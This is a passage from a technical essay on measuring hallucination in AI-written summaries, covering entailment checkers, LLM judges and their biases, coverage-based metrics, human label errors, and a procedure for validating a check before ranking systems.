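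An entailment model with fixed weights gives the same score for the same texts, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A prompted judge may give a different score on a second run, and its provider may replace the underlying model. Repeatability makes it easier to trace a changed score to a changed summary, but the entailment model also repeats its mistakes, and rerunning it adds no information. Users still have to keep the chunk length, threshold and averaging rule the same, and if the model is hosted, they need to know which version produced each score.

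Gharsallah and colleagues warn that evaluation becomes circular when a judge shares biases with the model it grades. A separate natural language inference (NLI) model does not generate summaries, so it avoids the self-preference that can affect an LLM judge. Researchers lose that advantage when they prompt GPT-4o to decide entailment, as Wan and colleagues did.

A scorer can also depend on particular LLMs through its training data. GPT-4 generated much of MiniCheck's training data, so MiniCheck may be best at recognizing the kinds of errors GPT-4 generated. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that the open version of HHEM was trained partly on RAGTruth, a collection of labeled outputs from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2. This version may be less sensitive to newer models' errors if RAGTruth contains few similar ones.

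## Whether a wider spread is a better measurement

If a program gave each of eight summarization systems a fixed random number between 0 and 1, the highest and lowest numbers would typically be about 0.78 apart. The highest and lowest hallucination scores that GPT-4.1 gave eight systems on the 445 contracts were 0.00225 apart. The random ranking would also be the same on any set of documents, so nobody could dismiss it as noise, but it would not measure anything about the summaries.

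Systems' average scores can differ visibly even when the scores are random. If we score each contract summary 1 or 0 by tossing a coin, the averages of eight equally accurate systems will typically spread over about 0.07. In the ServiceNow study, the spread was 0.057 for direct faithfulness scores and 0.05 for claim-level scores. Real scores vary less from summary to summary than coin tosses do, so these spreads may well reflect differences between the systems, but we can't tell from their size alone.

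Discrimination is a measure's ability to rank systems correctly by the quality it is supposed to capture. Testing it requires summaries whose errors are known because people either found them or planted them.

Some research on evaluation leaves this step out. *Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a "discriminability score" for benchmarks:

discriminability = (standard deviation of system scores / mean score) × √(share of system pairs more than 0.02 apart)

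According to the paper, values above 0.4 indicate good differentiation. The fixed random numbers would typically score about 0.57.

Comparing the spread with the noise is better than looking at the spread alone. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) checked whether a benchmark ranked small language models, trained on 25 different collections of text, in the same order as larger models trained on the same collections. Spread divided by noise predicted how often the rankings matched, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither spread nor noise predicted it alone. But the larger models were scored on the same benchmark, so this only tests whether a ranking repeats. Giving each text collection a fixed random score would also produce a ranking that repeats perfectly, so repeating doesn't show that the benchmark measures the right thing.

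### The preservation metrics

The researchers at ServiceNow responded to their crowded scores with three new metrics. GPT-4.1 first lists a document's facts, the questions it answers and the attributes of the people, products and other entities in it. It labels each item as a main point or a supporting detail, then checks which items a summary preserves. The fact preservation score is

(main facts kept / all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept / all supporting facts)

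The second factor lowers a summary's score for including too much detail. In one of the study's examples, the source is a page of camera settings with four main facts and three supporting ones. A summary that keeps two main facts and one supporting fact scores 2/4 × 2/3 = 0.33. GPT-4o's summary keeps three main facts and two supporting ones, and scores 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25.

Question preservation has the same form, while entity preservation is simply the share of attributes kept. On the contracts, the three metrics have spreads of 0.34, 0.48 and 0.32:

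| Model | Claim-level faithfulness | Fact preservation | Question preservation | Entity preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
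| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

*Preserving What Matters* concludes that these metrics "restore discrimination", but much of the spread comes from GPT-4o. Without that model, the spreads shrink to 0.11, 0.15 and 0.18.

More importantly, the three preservation metrics measure coverage. GPT-4o, which has the best claim-level faithfulness but the worst coverage, comes last on all three. Across the eight models, fact preservation has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of key facts covered and about −0.3 with claim-level faithfulness. With so few models, the −0.3 could easily be due to chance, but these results give no evidence that models with higher preservation scores make fewer errors.

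The Mill Bridge summary shows how much the two qualities can differ. Suppose the list for that article has two main facts (the council voted to delay the repairs, and the delay lasts until 2027) and six supporting ones (the 7-4 vote, the mayor's request, the rise in costs, the access for cars, the ban on lorries and the petition). The faulty summary keeps both main facts and five supporting ones, so it scores 1 × (1 − 5/6) = 0.17. Correcting the mistake about lorries would give the summary all six supporting facts and lower its score to 0. Adding an invented construction date wouldn't change the score, because the metric counts only items on the list.

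The researchers reasonably reply that the right metric depends on what the summary is for. They recommend entity preservation for contracts, question preservation for digests that must answer the main questions, and fact preservation for short briefings. They point out that GPT-4.1-mini beats every larger model on question and entity preservation, so a team that looked only at the tightly clustered scores might pay for a bigger model and get less useful summaries. If all eight models are accurate enough, coverage may be what a buyer needs to compare.

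That would make the metrics useful for a different question, though it is still unclear whether they are accurate even for that one. On the bug-report screenshots, human-written summaries averaged 0.40 for fact preservation, lower than seven of the eight models. Their writers weren't aiming for a high score on this metric, but the result means that nobody should assume a higher score means a better summary. The researchers acknowledge that they treat spread as "resolving power" and have yet to compare the metrics with human preferences.

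### A spread produced by omissions

The study's 100-word summaries of grouped documents show how a wide spread can mislead. Their hallucination scores ranged from 3.6 to 7.0, mainly because the judge treated omissions as fabrications. For example, if a summary said that a permit program had been amended, the judge could mark it down for omitting the law's number and year, which appeared in the longer reference text.

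These scores show no obvious ceiling, and anyone choosing by them alone would have picked Internal-L, ServiceNow's own model. It averaged 7.0, while Claude-3.7-Sonnet averaged 4.7. The claim-level check reversed their order, with Claude the most faithful of the five models at 0.99 and Internal-L the least at 0.73. GPT-4.1 produced both sets of scores, so the claim-level check isn't an independent standard, but the two rankings can't both be right. Internal-L also broke the 100-word limit most often. Longer summaries leave out less, which may have raised its score, though the researchers caution that their data don't establish this.

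### Claims against whole summaries

Human-labelled summaries allow a more direct test of whether checking claims separately improves discrimination. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by researchers at Vectara and the University of Waterloo, compares the two approaches on four datasets: summaries by older systems, two collections of summaries by language models from around 2023, and FaithBench, a deliberately difficult set. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The prompted models judged whole summaries using two prompts.

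| Checker | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% and 77.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 72.1% | 75.0% and 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% and 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% and 58.2% |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| MiniCheck, 355M | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| AlignScore-large, 355M | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110M | 67.1% | 65.8% |

Splitting summaries into claims helped several small models and hurt the strongest ones. If GPT-4o's errors were similar for two systems, a true gap of eight percentage points between them would shrink to about 3.7 points when it judged claims and about 4.4 points with its better whole-summary prompt.

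A likely reason is that splitting raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested an entailment model on news summaries. When the model checked each summary as a whole, 83% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 52% of the unfaithful summaries because a local error had little effect on the overall result. A claim-by-claim version often caught 95% or more, with more false alarms. That version also read the source in pieces of several sizes, so splitting may not explain all of the improvement. Splitting can help a small model that misses local errors a lot, but a strong judge already finds many of them, so the extra false alarms may outweigh the gain.

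The Vectara and Waterloo comparison can't confirm this explanation, since it gave the prompted models different instructions for claims and for whole summaries. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) controlled for that by giving four judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, matching instructions for both approaches. On one set of answers to questions, every judge was more accurate when judging the whole answer than when checking claims, by 7 to 15.5 points. The difference came mostly from partly supported answers. On a second set the advantage was smaller, and on a third, checking claims was slightly more accurate. So which approach works better depends on the material as well as the strength of the judge.

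Specialized models don't have a clear advantage either. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that a basic prompted judge was competitive with popular detectors on answers and summaries based on supplied documents.

### FaithBench and FaithJudge

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from summaries by ten language models on Vectara's leaderboard, keeping the articles on which five automatic detectors, including GPT-4o, disagreed most. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, marked the errors. They labeled an unsupported addition "benign" if it was true or sensible enough for a reader to accept, and "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about it.

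In the original tests, the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 58%, barely better than guessing. When the Vectara and Waterloo researchers later left out the benign and questionable cases, the best result rose to 68.8%, for o3-mini.

These figures don't estimate accuracy on ordinary summaries. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, at most three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries can't exceed 60%. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of language models and detectors apply only to challenging samples. FaithBench is useful as a stress test because it tests detectors on errors they disagree about. It also shows that difficult texts can separate systems by human-confirmed errors. The share of summaries with a clear, unwanted hallucination ranged from 39% for GPT-4o to 74% for Command-R.

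FaithJudge gives a judge much more help. When the judge grades a summary of a FaithBench article, its prompt includes the other nine summaries of that article, with the annotators' labels and the passages they marked. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. As the prompt included more annotated summaries, sensitivity rose and specificity fell slightly.

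The examples did not help every judge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.8% with them, about the same as without them. The method also works only for articles that people have already annotated. Some of the gain may come from different models making the same mistake about the same article. If so, FaithJudge would do less well on a new system that makes different mistakes.

FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human ranking. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed the annotators' order in six, and Vectara's leaderboard reversed it in 16. But Bao and colleagues' 2024 hallucination rates imply only about six reversals for the leaderboard. The 2025 comparison used more articles and a different rule for combining annotators' labels, and the leaderboard itself changes over time. With ten models, such differences can affect the number of reversals as much as the choice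 of detector does.

### A test with graded errors

Gharsallah and colleagues found a clear advantage for claims. They took 100 questions with known answers and wrote five versions of each answer, ranging from a correct paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In one example, the mildest alteration changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, and the most severe also says the colonies became free from Spanish rule. A good measure should score each version lower than the one before.

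They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is −1 if the score falls at every step. Six open models that judged whole answers reached −0.70 to −0.86, while methods that split the answers into claims reached −0.94 to −0.96. Llama-3.3-70B scored −0.86 when it judged whole answers and −0.94 when it only split them into claims for a small entailment model to check.

This result doesn't contradict the Vectara and Waterloo findings, because ranking answers by severity is a different task from deciding whether a summary contains any error. Suppose a verifier catches every false claim but also rejects 5% of true ones. It checks five answers of ten claims each, with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 false claims. Their average scores will be 0.95, 0.76, 0.57, 0.38 and 0.19, so the verifier will nearly always rank them correctly. Under the strict rule, the same verifier would wrongly fail about 40% of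 fully correct answers.

The design of the graded test also suits claim-based methods. Each level changes roughly another fifth of an answer's facts, and the claim-based score measures how much of the answer still agrees with the correct version. Systems near the ceiling have much smaller differences, such as how often one claim in twenty is wrong.

Gharsallah and colleagues also compared each answer with a short correct answer rather than a long source, and they tested no leading proprietary model as a judge. Their results are good evidence that claim scores track large differences in accuracy, but they provide little evidence about systems that rarely make mistakes.

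### From single verdicts to system rankings

Even a reliable accuracy figure for single summaries doesn't show how well a check ranks systems. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checks on human-labelled claims from summaries and answers. GPT-4-turbo and a small version of MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy on a set of interview summaries, but GPT-4-turbo underestimated the best system's error rate by 12.3 percentage points, while MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2. When Godbole and Jia applied the strict rule to whole responses, these gaps grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

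They then tested pairs of systems on eight datasets, counting a check as wrong on a pair if it found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. GPT-4-turbo was wrong on 26% of the pairs on average, and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on 20%. No check rated a system significantly better when the human labels showed it was significantly worse. Such reversals may therefore be rare when the human labels show a significant difference, but for most pairs the labels showed none.

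Writing style can also affect a ranking. In summaries and long answers, the checks caught only about half of the unsupported claims that repeated much of the source's wording. They also rejected supported claims more often when the wording differed from the source's. A system that copies most of its text and changes one detail therefore has an advantage over an equally accurate system that paraphrases.

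Inaccurate verdicts can still rank systems well if the mistakes are similar for all systems and the systems differ a lot. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges disagreed mainly about texts of similar quality, which limits the effect on rankings. This helps least near the ceiling, where systems differ little in quality. The 2026 paper also found that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons.

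### Asking the judge to choose

Pairwise comparison avoids the ceiling because the judge has to pick one of two summaries and can't give both full marks. But the judge has to pick even when the summaries are equally good, and something other than quality may then decide the result.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four models summarize 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner. When the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, that share fell to 57%.

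The order of the summaries then became the main problem. The researchers showed each pair twice, with the positions swapped. Depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, judges contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs. Choosing at random would produce this result on 50% of pairs. But in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judges favored the summary next to the article, so they weren't choosing at random.

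Letting the judges call the summaries equal and telling them to consider each criterion separately reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%. Zarei and colleagues stress that this makes the judges more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because the study had no human ratings for comparison. The judges also chose by overall quality, so even a perfectly consistent preference might reflect style or coverage rather than factual accuracy.

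*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested judges on answers designed to be equally good. In pairwise comparisons, judges avoided ties and preferred assertive, long-winded or flattering answers. When they scored each answer alone, they often correctly gave identical scores. Tied scores can therefore be more accurate than a ranking.

Judges also struggle when one summary really is more faithful. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) collected 250 such pairs from human-labelled data and counted a judge as correct only if it chose the more faithful summary in both orders. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 59.2%, and GPT-4o scored 50.8%. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which rates each summary separately, reached 70.4%.

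MiniCheck's lead is less impressive than it looks because the order of the summaries can't affect its scores, so guessing would give it about 50%, compared with 25% for o1. o1's accuracy would stay at 59.2% if all its failures were consistent mistakes, but would rise to about 80% if they were all contradictory choices and coin tosses settled those pairs. The published faithfulness result doesn't show where in that range o1 belongs.

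### When the human labels are wrong

All these tests treat human labels as the truth, but people make mistakes. *Averaging Bias* found that people sometimes pass summaries with a single error. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reviewed labels for SummEval and QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the original label didn't all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

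When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. But when only GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the label, they sided with the model in just 1 of 12 cases in QAGS-C and 3 of 10 in SummEval.

The new labels also changed the gap between the two models. On QAGS-C, Gemini's lead over GPT-5 Mini grew from 1.7 percentage points to 6.0. On SummEval, GPT-5 Mini's lead shrank from 1.8 points to an estimated 0.3. The leader on each dataset stayed the same, but the old labels gave a poor estimate of the margin.

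But the review favored the models in several ways. The reviewers, both of them authors on the paper, saw the models' explanations before deciding. If they couldn't agree, a majority vote decided, and each model had one of the five votes. They didn't check summaries where the label and both models agreed, so any error that all three missed stayed in the data. The study shows that the old labels contain mistakes, but it probably overstates how often the models were right.

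Faulty labels also affect the detectors themselves. Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of realistic label noise and found that it reduced detection performance.

### Validating a check before ranking systems with it

Godbole and Jia advise anyone who wants to say that one system hallucinates less than another to validate the check on output from both. Together with the other results, that suggests the following procedure:

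1. Write down what counts as an error, including how to treat omissions and true additions that the source doesn't support. Decide how large a difference between systems would matter.
2. Choose documents like the ones the systems will summarize in practice, and give every system the same ones.
3. Have at least two people label a sample of each system's summaries without seeing the check's verdicts or the systems' names. The sample has to include summaries that the check passed, since reviewing only flagged summaries can't reveal missed errors.
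4. Review disagreements between the labels and the check, but hide the check's explanation until the reviewers have decided. Review some cases of agreement as well.
5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each system. Compare summaries that copy the source's wording with summaries that paraphrase it, and facts from one passage with facts that combine distant passages.
6. Make controlled changes. A planted error should lower the score. Leaving out a detail shouldn't lower it unless the omission misleads, and adding a true but empty sentence shouldn't hide an error. Two batches of summaries from the same system should come out about equal.
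7. Compare the check's ranking with the human error counts, including pairs of systems that the labels can't separate. A check that finds a clear winner in such a pair needs a closer look.

If the check produces a score, someone also has to choose the cutoff below which a summary or claim counts as unfaithful. Godbole and Jia tried several ways of choosing it with news summaries by six systems. With the default cutoff, the systems' estimated error rates were off by 3.9 percentage points on average. Choosing the cutoff that gave the correct error rate for one system reduced the average error for the other five to 1.9 points. Choosing the cutoff with the best balanced accuracy increased it to 14.8.

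They also tried the standard correction for a check's known error rates. When they measured those rates on the system with the fewest hallucinations, the corrected estimates for the other systems were off by 65.6 points on average, because the first system's output contained too few errors to show how often the check missed them. A team shouldn't calibrate a check only on its best system, even though that is often the system it cares about most.

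The procedure takes a lot of human work. In the earlier example, about 135 human-labelled summaries per system were enough to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 10%. A team with that many reliable labels can already rank those two systems without an automatic check. Validation is worth the work when the team will use the check on many more summaries or on later versions of the same systems. Each new version still needs a fresh sample of labels, in case its errors are harder to detect.
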